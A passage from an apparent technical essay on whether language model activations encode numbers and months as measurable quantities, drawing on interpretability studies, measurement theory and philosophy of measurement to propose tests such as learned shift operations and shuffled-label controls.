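GPT-J's radii mostly grow with the period, which makes the real distances smoother than those in the example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that distances after the first layer generally keep growing as the difference between the numbers rises to 99, though less than proportionally, with a visible period of 10. Circles alone couldn't produce that growth, because 0 and 99 would be as close together as 0 and 1.

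The columns of C are not all at right angles either. The linear column is noticeably similar to the sine column with period 100. If k is the cosine of the angle between these two columns and r is the length of the sine column, d² gains the term

2ckr(a − b)[sin(2πa/100) − sin(2πb/100)].

This adds 50ckr for the step from 0 to 25 and subtracts the same amount for the step from 25 to 50, so two equal steps have different lengths. A later layer could correct this with a linear map, much as it could correct a stretched ring of weekdays. The equal-step test suggested for weekdays also applies here. A single linear map plus a constant should take each number's vector to the next number's vector. In the eight dimensions that the helix occupies, the map and constant together have 72 adjustable parameters and must meet 792 conditions.

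### What each part preserves

The linear term can support both the order of the numbers and the sizes of their differences, because a unit that takes the dot product with the right direction computes a value that rises by the same amount at each step. Each circle preserves only a remainder. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, the one with period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. The last digit determines the other two remainders, so the circles with periods 2 and 5 add no information about an exact number.

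The circle with period 100 alone can identify every number from 0 to 99, but it puts neighbouring numbers only 3.6° apart. With a radius of 1, that is a distance of 0.06, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. On a circle with period 10 and the same radius, neighbours are 0.62 apart. A network can take the approximate size from the period-100 circle or the line, and the last digit from the circles with shorter periods.

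Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line alone is enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Even a linear fit this close is therefore too imprecise for exact sums.

It is hard to tell how much the line contributes to addition. Removing it from the fit lowers the patching score only from 7.21 to 6.83, but the circle with period 100 may make up for some of the loss, since its sine alone accounts for 61% of the variance in a over the range 0 to 99. There is good evidence that the interval part of the code describes how the activations are arranged, but only weak evidence that addition uses it.

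The four circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which all divide 100, so they put 20 and 120 in the same place. Since the sums run up to 198, the model needs something besides the circles to separate such answers. The linear term could do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many of the neurons that write GPT-J's answer have a period of 200, which would also separate them.

### Do the activations encode ratios?

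A ratio scale needs an operation that adds. Of the number studies described so far, Kantamneni and Tegmark's comes closest to finding one. They propose that GPT-J adds by rotation, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into an answer. In some layers, patching in the nine-parameter helix for a + b works better than patching in 27 principal components.

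If an operation in the network takes the vectors for a and b to the vector for a + b, it would do for numbers what laying rods end to end does for lengths, and only the choice of unit would be arbitrary. It would then make sense to say that the network encodes 6 as twice 3, because 3 + 3 = 6.

The argument works only if the model uses the line to add. On the circles alone, 60 + 60 and 10 + 10 both come to 20, so 20 would be twice 60 as well as twice 10. A researcher could test the line's role by shifting only the linear part of each number and checking whether the linear part of the sum shifts by the combined amount. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J combines the two helices, and their evidence for the helix of a + b is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well. The helix also falls short on multiplication by 1.5, the task most directly about ratios. The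 case for a ratio scale therefore remains indirect.

Models' similarity ratings for numbers seem to depend partly on the ratios between them. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are, for all pairs from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a logarithmic distance that is practically equal to one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. By this measure, 5 and 10 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. This distance fitted the ratings better than plain differences did, but it didn't fully explain them, because the ratings also depended on how the numbers were written.

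### Numerals or magnitudes

A numeral is a string of symbols that stands for an amount, or magnitude. Hu and colleagues describe the triple-code model, an influential theory of human number sense with separate codes for written digits, number words and approximate magnitudes. A similar distinction matters for the helix because its periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 fit decimal notation suspiciously well, so the network might be encoding how numbers are written rather than how large they are.

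Changing the notation distinguishes properties of a numeral from properties of its magnitude. Thirty is written 36 in base 8, so "ends in 0" describes the decimal numeral, while "greater than 20" describes the magnitude. Remainders are harder to classify because the remainder of 30 after division by 10 is the same in any notation, but decimal notation shows it as the last digit. A decimal device can still represent amounts, as an abacus with ten beads on each rod does, so decimal periods by themselves don't establish what the activations encode.

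If GPT-J's errors came from noise in an encoded magnitude, most wrong answers should be close to the right one. But of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% were exactly 10 too large. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failures to carry a digit caused these errors.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found the same kind of pattern in Llama 3 8B. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, and often not the last. They also asked it which of two numbers differing in a single digit was larger. Its accuracy was 94% when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A noisy magnitude code would make pairs that differ in the units digit by far the hardest, because they are less than 10 apart.

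Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000, with the digit's ten values evenly spaced around a circle. On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers. Probes for digits in most other bases were less than 20% accurate, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

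These probes can't distinguish digits from smooth waves. A circle for the tens digit would stay at one point from 30 to 39 and jump 36° at 40, whereas a circle with period 100 advances 3.6° at every number. If a linear probe turns the smooth circle back by 16.2°, every number lies within 16.2° of the point for its tens digit, so the nearest digit is always the right one. Comparing the step from 38 to 39 with the step from 39 to 40 would distinguish the two codes. In one relevant test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, and the activation for 93 landed between 89 and 95, roughly where a smooth circle would place it.

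To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva reversed an activation's position on one circle, which should change that digit by 5. With the prompt "375 + 0 =", reversing the position on the tens circle should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to it. A comparable edit along a linear magnitude direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, the circle edits were far from natural, because Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed part by 19. They also acknowledge that the model may encode numbers in other ways as well.

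### Similar spellings

Marjieh and colleagues measured the influence of spelling with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. For example, 100 and 200 are one change apart. Across the six models, logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the similarity ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Labelling the numbers as integers or as strings in the prompt moved the ratings towards one measure or the other but never removed the influence of spelling.

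A rating task is ambiguous because 100 and 200 look alike, so the models also had to choose a test tube. In one prompt, the required concentration was 785 parts per million, and the available tubes held 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube in 37% of such three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit cases. GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in fewer than 1% of cases at either length.

Digit circles would explain the mistake. If each of the three circles has radius 1, then 785 and 685 are 0.62 apart, because they differ by one step on the hundreds circle, while 785 and 791 are 2 apart, because they differ by one step on the tens circle and four on the units circle. A model that compared straight-line distances in this code would choose 685 as closer to 785. It would choose 791 if the code also had a large enough linear term, or a larger circle for the hundreds.

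Llama-3.1-8b shows evidence of both kinds of code. Marjieh and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers and another to predict their edit distance. The first probe's output correlated with logarithmic distance at 0.92, but also with edit distance at 0.39. In the models Cacioli studied, log magnitude explained 55–63% of the variance in distances between number activations, while the number of digits explained 8–15%. The number of digits is only a crude measure of a numeral's spelling, so this comparison may understate the influence of spelling.

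### Where the periods come from

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that a Fourier peak is weak evidence of a usable code. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number appears in training text, probably because people favour round numbers. They then trained several small models on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for division by 10, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance despite having a larger peak.

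They explain the difference with a simple example that places each number from 0 to 999 on a line at five times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. If B is 0.03, numbers with the same last digit form a tight cluster, and a linear probe can read the digit almost perfectly. If B is 31, the clusters spread out and overlap so much that the probe does hardly better than chance. The Fourier peak at period 10 is the same in both cases, because it depends on the average position for each last digit and not on the spread around it.

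The peaks that led Kantamneni and Tegmark to the helix would therefore not have been enough evidence without their interventions. Even a high score on Fu and colleagues' linear test supports only a nominal claim about remainders, because the probe classifies numbers by remainder without testing the order of the remainders around the circle.

Their other experiments show how much the probe results depend on the training data. When they replaced each number in the text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes fell to chance. With ordinary text, probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 also stayed near chance. A number's magnitude determines those remainders too, so something other than magnitude must explain why the probes do better for 2, 5 and 10.

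The periods probably come from the notation. Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on sums of six-digit numbers in different bases. The probes were perfect for division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for division by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. These networks were trained only on arithmetic, so the result may not hold for language models, but it is good evidence that the numeral system can determine the periods.

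This would also explain why different models agree. Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, designed a probe, built from sine and cosine waves, that recovers numbers from the input vectors models assign to their tokens. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to later layers and to sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, wave-based probes usually identified more than 90% of numbers left out of the probes' training. The same 63 Fourier frequencies were strongest in the input vectors of all eight models compared. All of these models learned mainly from English text with decimal numerals, so a code for numerals would explain their agreement as well as a code for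 magnitudes would.

### Other bases and number words

Changing the notation while keeping the amount the same can separate the two interpretations. If the helix encodes magnitudes, "30", "thirty" and "36" labelled as base 8 should all have the same position, at least in the layers that do the arithmetic. If it encodes decimal numerals, the base-8 numeral should land near the ordinary 36. All three could also share a position while the helix's periods remain decimal. The network would then work like the abacus, converting each notation into a decimal code for amounts.

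Results are mixed on whether number words and digits share a code. Levy and Geva trained their digit probes only on digits, then applied them to the words from "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer the probes were right 68.6% of the time, which suggests that words and digits partly share a code. But Hu and colleagues found the two in separate areas of activation space, so any shared code probably occupies only some of the dimensions. Štefánik and colleagues recovered a majority of the words from "one" to "ten" in most models, but they fitted the probe to number words, so their result doesn't show that the words share a code with digits.

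English number words are a limited test because "twenty-two" is built from tens and units, just as "22" is. The French word for 90, *quatre-vingt-dix*, would be more informative because it means "four twenties and ten". Štefánik and colleagues note that Chinese and Japanese group large numbers by ten thousands and that models trained mainly on those languages might differ.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) compares ordinary decimals with scientific notation, in which 570 is 5.7 × 10². A single linear probe on Mistral-7B predicted the logarithm of numbers in both notations, with an R² above 0.998. The paper treats this as a noisy code for magnitude that doesn't depend on notation, but warns that the probes had overfitted to particular prompt formats. Both notations are also decimal, and a probe could get most of the logarithm from the exponent or the number of digits.

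Marjieh and colleagues also asked three models to rate the similarity of numbers written in base 4 and base 8. For Llama-3.1-70b, logarithmic distance explained 78% of the variance in base 10 but only 34% in base 4, while edit distance explained 11% in base 10 and 37% in base 4. The model's use of magnitude seems to depend on familiar notation, though the model may simply have failed to convert the base-4 numerals.

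An intervention could rule out that explanation. A researcher would first choose base-8 numerals that the model converts correctly, then take the linear map that moves each decimal number's vector to the next one and apply it to the activations for those numerals. If the helix encodes amounts, the base-8 numeral 37, which is 31 in decimal, should then behave like decimal 32. The researcher could also apply the map to the activation for base-8 77, which is 63 in decimal, and compare the result with the activation for base-8 100. This would show whether the step between them is an ordinary step of one or a break like the one at 100 in GPT-J.

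## Testing a scale claim on finite, noisy activations

The test proposed for base-8 numerals applies a map learned from some numbers to other numbers. Such a map never produces exactly the right vector, so a researcher has to decide how large an error counts as failure. The axioms of measurement theory specify no tolerance for error, because an axiom either holds or fails. Psychologists had the same problem when they tested axioms on people's judgements, and much of what they learned applies to activations.

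### Why one can't simply check the axioms

The centroids of the twelve months have 66 distances between them, which can be compared in 2,145 pairs. If noise reverses 1% of these comparisons, even a perfect encoding will show about 21 violations. A researcher who rejected a structure at the first violation would therefore reject nearly every true one.

Equalities are harder still to test, because two measured distances are practically never equal. The claim that consecutive months are equally far apart is therefore literally false of any real network. If we instead call two steps between months equal whenever a statistical test finds no significant difference between them, we might call all the steps equal only because we used too few prompts to detect a difference.

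Solvability has the opposite problem, because a finite sample can't refute it. The axiom requires that, for any two unequal steps, some number divides the larger step so that one part equals the smaller step. If none of the tested numbers does this, an untested number still might.

When a quantity takes very few values, almost any structure fits. Tiblias and colleagues labelled dates only by whether they fell in a warm or a cold month, then compared seven shapes on the activations for those dates. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, six shapes got exactly the same score. The seventh, a circle, failed only because its formula put the two labels a full turn apart, which placed them at the same point.

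The researcher can also choose among many layers, token positions, projections and measures of distance. Each extra analysis is another chance to find a pattern by accident, as in the search for weekday rings.

### Double cancellation

Conjoint measurement derives additive scales for two attributes from their joint effect on a third. It gave psychologists an axiom they could test on a small table of judgements. Suppose a listener hears a tone at level a, b or c in the left ear and at level x, y or z in the right, and judges only which of two combinations is louder overall. An additive scale exists if, for some functions f and g, ordering the combinations by f(left) + g(right) gives the same order as ordering them by loudness.

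One requirement, single cancellation, is that the levels in one ear keep the same order whatever the other ear hears. A stricter one is double cancellation:

If bx ≿ ay and cy ≿ bz, then cx ≿ az.

Additivity requires this because the two premises become f(b) + g(x) ≥ f(a) + g(y) and f(c) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(z). When we add them, f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the conclusion, f(c) + g(x) ≥ f(a) + g(z).

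The table ranks nine combinations from the quietest (1) to the loudest (9).

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| c | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The values increase along every row and column, so single cancellation holds. But no additive scale can produce this ranking, because bx is louder than ay (3 vs. 2) and cy is louder than bz (8 vs. 7), yet cx is quieter than az (5 vs. 6).

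Passing a cancellation test is stronger evidence when random rankings rarely pass. The nine combinations in a three-by-three table have 362,880 possible rankings, of which 1,512, or one in 240, satisfy single cancellation. Of those, 1,296 also satisfy double cancellation. A random ranking that satisfies single cancellation therefore has a six in seven chance of satisfying double cancellation too, so passing double cancellation is very weak evidence of additivity. Larger tables give a stricter test. A four-by-four table contains 16 three-by-three tables that must all pass, and only about one in 1.5 million random rankings satisfies even single cancellation.

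Larger tables also allow stricter conditions, such as triple cancellation with four levels. In 1964 Dana Scott proposed a series of these conditions, which test solvability and the Archimedean axiom indirectly.

Conjoint measurement could be useful for activations because it doesn't require a choice of distance between vectors. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses the number of characters so far in a line and the length of the next word to predict line breaks. A researcher could steer each quantity to four levels and rank the 16 resulting probabilities of a line break. If the model adds the two lengths, the ranking should satisfy double cancellation however the activations are spaced.

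### Twice, three times and six times as loud

Stevens had asked people to produce ratios of loudness, such as a tone twice as loud as another, and had treated the numbers as actual ratios. In 1996 Louis Narens separated two assumptions behind this practice. Commutativity requires that doubling the loudness of a tone and then tripling the result gives the same tone as tripling first and then doubling. Multiplicativity requires that both results also match the tone produced by making the original six times as loud in one step.

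Let W(p) be the ratio of loudness that a listener produces when asked for "p times as loud". Commutativity requires that W(2)·W(3) = W(3)·W(2), which is true for any W. Multiplicativity requires that W(2)·W(3) = W(6), which only some functions satisfy. The listener's adjustments support a ratio scale if they are commutative and satisfy some technical axioms. If multiplicativity fails, the ratios the listener produces don't all equal the numbers requested.

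Psychologists at the University of Regensburg tested both axioms in 2000. Ten listeners adjusted half-second tones, starting from one of two standard levels, and made each kind of adjustment 15 times. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. One typical listener reached 86.5 and 86.9 decibels by doubling and tripling the loudness in the two orders, but only 81.9 when asked to make the tone six times as loud. On average, doubling and tripling gave a louder tone than even asking listeners to make it seven times as loud.

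The failure of multiplicativity makes the success of commutativity more convincing. An experiment with very noisy adjustments would have passed both axioms because it could not have detected violations. Here the standard error of 15 adjustments was about 0.9 decibels, small enough to reveal the typical discrepancy of 5 decibels. A test on activations needs similar evidence that it can detect violations. A researcher could run the test on a structure known to be wrong, such as months in alphabetical order, to check that it fails.

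### Axioms with room for error

Statisticians have since developed probabilistic versions of the cancellation axioms, including Bayesian methods by George Karabatsos and colleagues and a frequentist alternative by Clintin Davis-Stober. In general, these methods treat each judgement as an underlying value plus noise, and require only the underlying values to satisfy the axioms. The analyst finds the values that best fit the data while satisfying the axioms, then tests whether the remaining misfit is larger than noise would produce.

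A simple way to test a scale claim on noisy activations is to resample the prompts and recompute the centroids each time. If the step from June to July is longer than the step from July to August in 104 of 200 samples, the data don't show which is longer. If it is longer in 198, the steps differ reliably, and the researcher then has to decide whether the difference is large enough to matter. The researcher can do this with a tolerance, such as a tenth of a step, fixed in advance so that it can't be adjusted to fit the result.

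Resampling accounts only for noise that varies from prompt to prompt. "March" and "May" are also English verbs, which could shift each word's centroid the same way in every sample. Using more prompts of the same kind would make the estimate of each centroid more precise but would not remove the shift.

### A worked example with months

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes the months as equally spaced around the year. To do so, the encoding must preserve the months' cyclic order and the equality of the steps between them. As well as these relations, the researcher fixes the layer, token position, prompts and distance measure before looking at any activations, or at least fixes a rule for choosing them using months excluded from the final test.

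The next step is to write down what rival structures predict. The table gives three predicted distances as multiples of the distance from January to February. The logarithmic line places month n at log n, and the clusters are all equally far apart.

| Structure | November to December | January to July | January to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.13 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
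| Circle | 1 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Unordered clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These three distances are enough to separate all four structures. An average over all 66 distances would be less sensitive, because most pairs of months provide little evidence about whether the year wraps round.

The researcher then fits each structure to eight of the months and measures how well it places the other four. There are 495 ways to choose the four, so the researcher can repeat the test with different choices instead of relying on one that may be lucky. The test has to hold out whole months, not just some of the sentences about months used in the fit.

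The researcher shuffles the names of the months and repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of layer, to find out what score chance would produce. The shuffle must be consistent, so that, for example, every sentence about June is relabeled October. This keeps the twelve clusters intact and destroys only their order. If the true names score better than 999 random shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the months are twelve unordered clusters, the true names should score no better than the shuffled ones.

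Shuffling individual sentences is a much weaker control. It also destroys the link between each activation and its month, so any model that distinguishes the months will beat it.

### Comparing shapes in practice

Supervised multidimensional scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, automates part of this procedure. It fits a linear map from activations to a proposed shape, such as dates placed round a circle, and measures the mismatch on held-out sentences as the stress,

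S = Σ(distance between projected activations − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)²,

where both sums run over pairs of sentences. The score is −log S, so higher is better.

The prompts describe three people doing the same thing on different dates, at different times or for different lengths of time, then ask a question such as who did it first. In most of the models, the best shapes were a circle for dates, a logarithmic line for durations, a semicircle for twentieth-century events and clusters for seasons. The table shows some average scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

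| Shape | Dates | Durations | Times of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.87 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 2.94 | 0.60 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 2.10 | 0.96 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Best shape with shuffled labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

For dates, a circle fits only slightly better than a semicircle, although the circle places December next to January and the semicircle places them at opposite ends. One reason may be that the score averages over pairs of dates, and if dates are spread evenly over the year, only one pair in 16 is more than nine months apart. With ordinary cross-validation, Tiblias and colleagues often couldn't separate the best shape from the next two or three. They separated them by resampling the data 500 times, but resampling adds no new sentences, so the resulting statistical significance is weak evidence.

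Clusters could not have been the best fit for dates, because Tiblias and colleagues projected the activations to three dimensions, where at most four points can all be equally far from one another. That is enough for four seasons but not for twelve months or 365 days.

For durations, the logarithmic line fits clearly better than the alternatives, but Tiblias and colleagues warn that the durations they chose were spaced roughly logarithmically. A model that preserved only the order of these durations and placed them at equal intervals would therefore look logarithmic too. A fairer test would add equal spacing by rank as an alternative and include durations for which rank and logarithm differ, such as every whole number of days from 20 to 30.

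The shuffled labels show that the method doesn't impose a shape on every set of activations. The circle for times of day is barely better than chance at the final token (1.21 against 0.99), and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the margin is only 0.07. But the control seems to have shuffled labels across individual sentences rather than swapping whole values, because the score for clusters of seasons also collapsed, and consistently renaming the four seasons would have left that score unchanged. The control is good evidence that activations distinguish dates, but much weaker evidence that they preserve a particular order or spacing.

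The best-fitting shape also depends on the question. When Tiblias and colleagues kept the dates but asked who did something in spring, the activations at the final token formed clusters instead of a circle. Anyone making a claim about scale type therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the layer and position.

To test whether the model uses these shapes, the researchers added random noise to the few dimensions that held the shape, at the date token in the first layer. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, whereas noise in random sets of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the dimensions that held the shape. But noise blurs a date's identity as well as its position in the year, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the circle. Working out who did something first doesn't require a circle, since the dates can be ordered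 along a line from January to December.

### Learning "+3"

If steps are equal, a single operation takes every value to the value three steps later. The form of that operation depends on the structure:

- On a line, "+3" adds the same vector to every activation.
- On a circle of twelve months, it rotates every activation by 90° about the centre.
- On the number helix, it moves every activation three units along the line and turns the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 by 180°, 216°, 108° and 10.8°.
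- On a logarithmic line, it has no fixed size, because equal steps there are equal ratios.

Repeatedly adding three months divides the year into three separate loops: January, April, July and October; February, May, August and November; and March, June, September and December. A researcher can therefore choose the plane and learn the rotation from two loops, and hold out every month in the third. The two loops give eight pairs of months, or 16 conditions, while a rotation about a known centre has only one adjustable number, the angle.

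On an evenly spaced ring, the learned rotation takes March to June, June to September, and so on. If the result is off by less than 15°, it is still closest to the right month.

The uneven ring described earlier fails the test, as it should. Its steps are 20° from January to July and 40° from July back to January. The months in each of the eight training pairs are 60° to 120° apart, with an average of 90°. If January is at 0°, March is at 40°, so the learned rotation takes it to 130°, where the nearest month is July, at 120°, instead of June. September, at 200°, goes to 290°, where the nearest month is November instead of December.

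The learned rotations should also add up, so that "+3" followed by "+4" equals "+7". Comparing only the angles can mislead. On the same uneven ring, the training pairs give average rotations of 90° for "+3", 120° for "+4" and 210° for "+7", which add up exactly. The failure appears only when one applies the rotations to unseen months. The "+7" rotation moves June from 100° to 310°, which is closest to December, but the correct answer is January.

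Combining the three rotations shows whether small errors accumulate. If each rotation placed every unseen month exactly, their sum would automatically be right. A "+3" rotation of 95° instead of 90° misses by only 5° the first time. After four applications, which should return every month to its starting point, the result is 20° off and closest to the wrong month. Four applications also distinguish a circle from a line, because repeatedly adding the same vector never leads back to the start.

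Comparing "+3 then +4" with "+4 then +3" corresponds to the loudness experiment's test of commutativity, and comparing either with "+7" corresponds to its test of multiplicativity. Rotations about one centre always commute, as do additions of fixed vectors, so order can matter only if the researcher allows more general maps. The comparison with "+7" tests whether the labels on the operations mean what they appear to mean.

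Passing the shift test doesn't establish cyclic order. On a ring where neighbouring months are five positions apart, "+3" is a turn of 450°, which is equivalent to 90°, so that ring also passes.

### Applying the shift inside the network

The researcher tests whether the model responds to the shift by applying the learned "+3" to the activation at "March" while the model completes "Two months after March is". The answer should change from May to August. Applying "+3" and then "+4" should change the answer to December. For comparison, the researcher can move the activation the same distance in a random direction, or apply a map learned from shuffled month names.

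A model that only looks up which of twelve regions the activation lies in would also pass this test. A question about two months could reveal more. Suppose the model has to say how many months July comes after April, and the researcher rotates both activations by half a step. A model that compares the angles should still answer three, because the difference between them hasn't changed. A model that first identifies each month would have two ambiguous inputs, so its answers should become unreliable.

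### Patterns that come from the method

Even in a careful intervention, the researchers' choices can be enough to produce a pattern. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined several reported parallels between language models and brains, using 17 models with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues showed models the numbers 1 to 40 to test whether individual neurons respond more strongly as numbers grow or respond most to one particular number. When they selected neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose response rose or fell steadily. This was inevitable, because a neuron that responds most to numbers around 20, with its response falling equally on either side, has a correlation of about zero.

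When researchers used a quadratic curve, which can have a peak, to select neurons, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model. These made up 43% of the top 30 in Llama-3.1-70B but none of the top 30 in Qwen3-14B. A quadratic curve would still miss a neuron that responds to every tenth number, a kind one might expect from the number helix. Neurons selected by any criterion are therefore poor evidence for the scale type of a whole code.

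Wu and colleagues also steered models towards concepts such as Paris. They first used a common approach, which adds a vector at a fixed layer without normalizing its length and measures the probability of the answer's first token. The effect appeared to grow steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models. But activations differ in length between models, and the same nominal strength changed the activation by 12% of its length in some models and 27% in others.

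Wu and colleagues then expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength using concepts they kept out of the final test. Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. They rightly call this an absence of a detectable trend, since a moderate increase remains possible.

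They also report that correcting any one of the three choices (units, measure of success, or layer and strength) removes the trend. The evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment that separated these choices, one confidence interval ran from −2.87 to 4.05, too wide to exclude a large trend in either direction.

The shift test is less exposed to this problem because the learned "+3" sets how far to move the activation, so there is no strength to tune. The researcher still has to choose the layer, and should choose it using months or numbers that the final test doesn't use. Wu and colleagues found that steering worked best about 80% of the way through the Qwen3 models, but a shift at a number or month token may have to be made at a much earlier layer, before the model copies the information to later positions.

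## Objections to structure preservation as the standard

A researcher who runs the tests above assumes that encoding a quantity means preserving its structure. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed that idea for decades, mostly in arguments about scientific models and mental tests. Several of their objections apply to networks too.

### A misplaced month

Suppose a network places the months correctly round a ring, except that June and July have swapped places. The objection from error runs as follows:

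1. A map either is a homomorphism or it isn't, and one swapped pair is enough to stop it from being one.
2. A network with one swapped pair can still encode the months, with a mistake about June and July.
3. Therefore encoding the months can't be the same thing as having a homomorphism.

The ring with June and July swapped also perfectly preserves the structure of a different calendar, in which July comes before June. Nobody could tell from the structure alone whether the network represents our calendar with a small error or this other calendar correctly.

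Philosophers of science have had the same argument about scientific models. In *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006), Bartels separates a representation's content, or what it could stand for, from its target, or what it actually stands for. Homomorphism determines the content, while a causal process or someone's intention determines the target, so a representation can misrepresent its target. In *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, Pero and Suárez reply that homomorphism is the wrong condition for distinguishing representation from misrepresentation, and that weakening it doesn't help.

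Bartels's distinction works well for activations because the prompts supply the target. The encoding map assigns to June whatever activation the word "June" produces, so that activation is about June even if June and July have swapped places on the ring. If the model says that July follows May and that August follows June, its mistakes match the swap, which is good evidence that it uses the ring and has June in the wrong place. If it answers correctly, later layers either correct the position or ignore it.

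Another reply is that the homomorphism is an idealisation. Luce and Suppes call even the empirical structure "a drastic reduction of the entire experimental activity", so the theory never described raw data. On this view, activations only have to come close enough to the ideal.

For evenly spaced whole numbers, we can calculate how much position error is small enough to keep unequal gaps in the right order. Suppose the number n should lie at αn + β, where α is the spacing between consecutive numbers, and every actual position is within εα of that. The gap between any two numbers is then wrong by at most 2εα, and the difference between two gaps by at most 4εα. Unequal gaps should differ by at least α. So if ε is below ¼, the network preserves the order of all unequal gaps, but equal gaps come out only roughly equal.

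A single large error exceeds this tolerance, however small the others are. The researcher could exempt the number with that error, but the exemptions need a limit. Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved that any 100 numbers placed at different points on a line include at least ten whose positions either all rise or all fall as the numbers increase. A researcher free to discard 90 numbers would therefore find an order even in pure noise.

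Because of the objection from error, exact homomorphism cannot be a complete definition of encoding. Researchers can still use it as an ideal and measure how far activations depart from it, as long as they fix the tolerance and the number of allowed exceptions beforehand.

### Whether there is a quantity to find

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that an attribute is quantitative because of its own structure, and that the availability of a structure-preserving map is at best a consequence. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he argues that length has an additive structure whether or not anyone assigns numbers to it. The claim that an attribute has such a structure is an empirical hypothesis, which may be false, and constructing a scale can't make it true.

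Michell divides measurement into a scientific task, finding out whether the attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, devising a procedure for measuring it. He thinks psychologists skipped the first. Of 44 psychology books he checked, 39 followed Stevens in defining measurement as some version of assigning numerals to things by a rule, and none mentioned estimating a ratio to a unit, the usual definition in physics. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. A linear probe is an instrument that outputs a number for every activation, but building one doesn't establish that the network has a quantity for it to measure.

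It isn't obvious what fact Michell's realism would require in a network, but the best candidate is how the network treats its own states. The fact can't be about numbers themselves, since 30 is twice 15 whatever any network does, or about positions in activation space, since distances there have an additive structure even in an untrained network. A fact about how the network treats its states might be that the change that makes it treat a count of 10 as 13 also makes it treat 50 as 53. Training determined whether this is so before anyone looked, and a researcher can be wrong about it. Realism about quantities in networks is therefore reasonable, and it is another reason to require that the network use the structure.

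The philosopher Jo Wolff's version of realism fits this case well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff counts an attribute as quantitative if the translations of its structure form an Archimedean ordered group. Translations are shifts such as "+3". They form a group if any two combine into another and each has an inverse. The group is Archimedean if enough repetitions of any forward shift exceed any other shift. A learned "+3" that works on held-out numbers is therefore evidence for a quantity, at least if we treat those numbers as a sample from an unlimited range.

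Months can't pass this test, because twelve repetitions of "+1" lead back to the start. They also fail Michell's axioms, which require that, of two different magnitudes, exactly one equals the other plus something. With months, nine equals three plus six, but three also equals nine plus six, since fifteen steps around the year end in the same place as three. Even if a network represented the months as a perfect ring and made full use of it, it would therefore preserve a structure without encoding a quantity in Michell's or Wolff's sense. The objection succeeds to that extent, because preserving structure is a broader notion than encoding a quantity. A claim that activations encode a quantity has to specify an additive structure.

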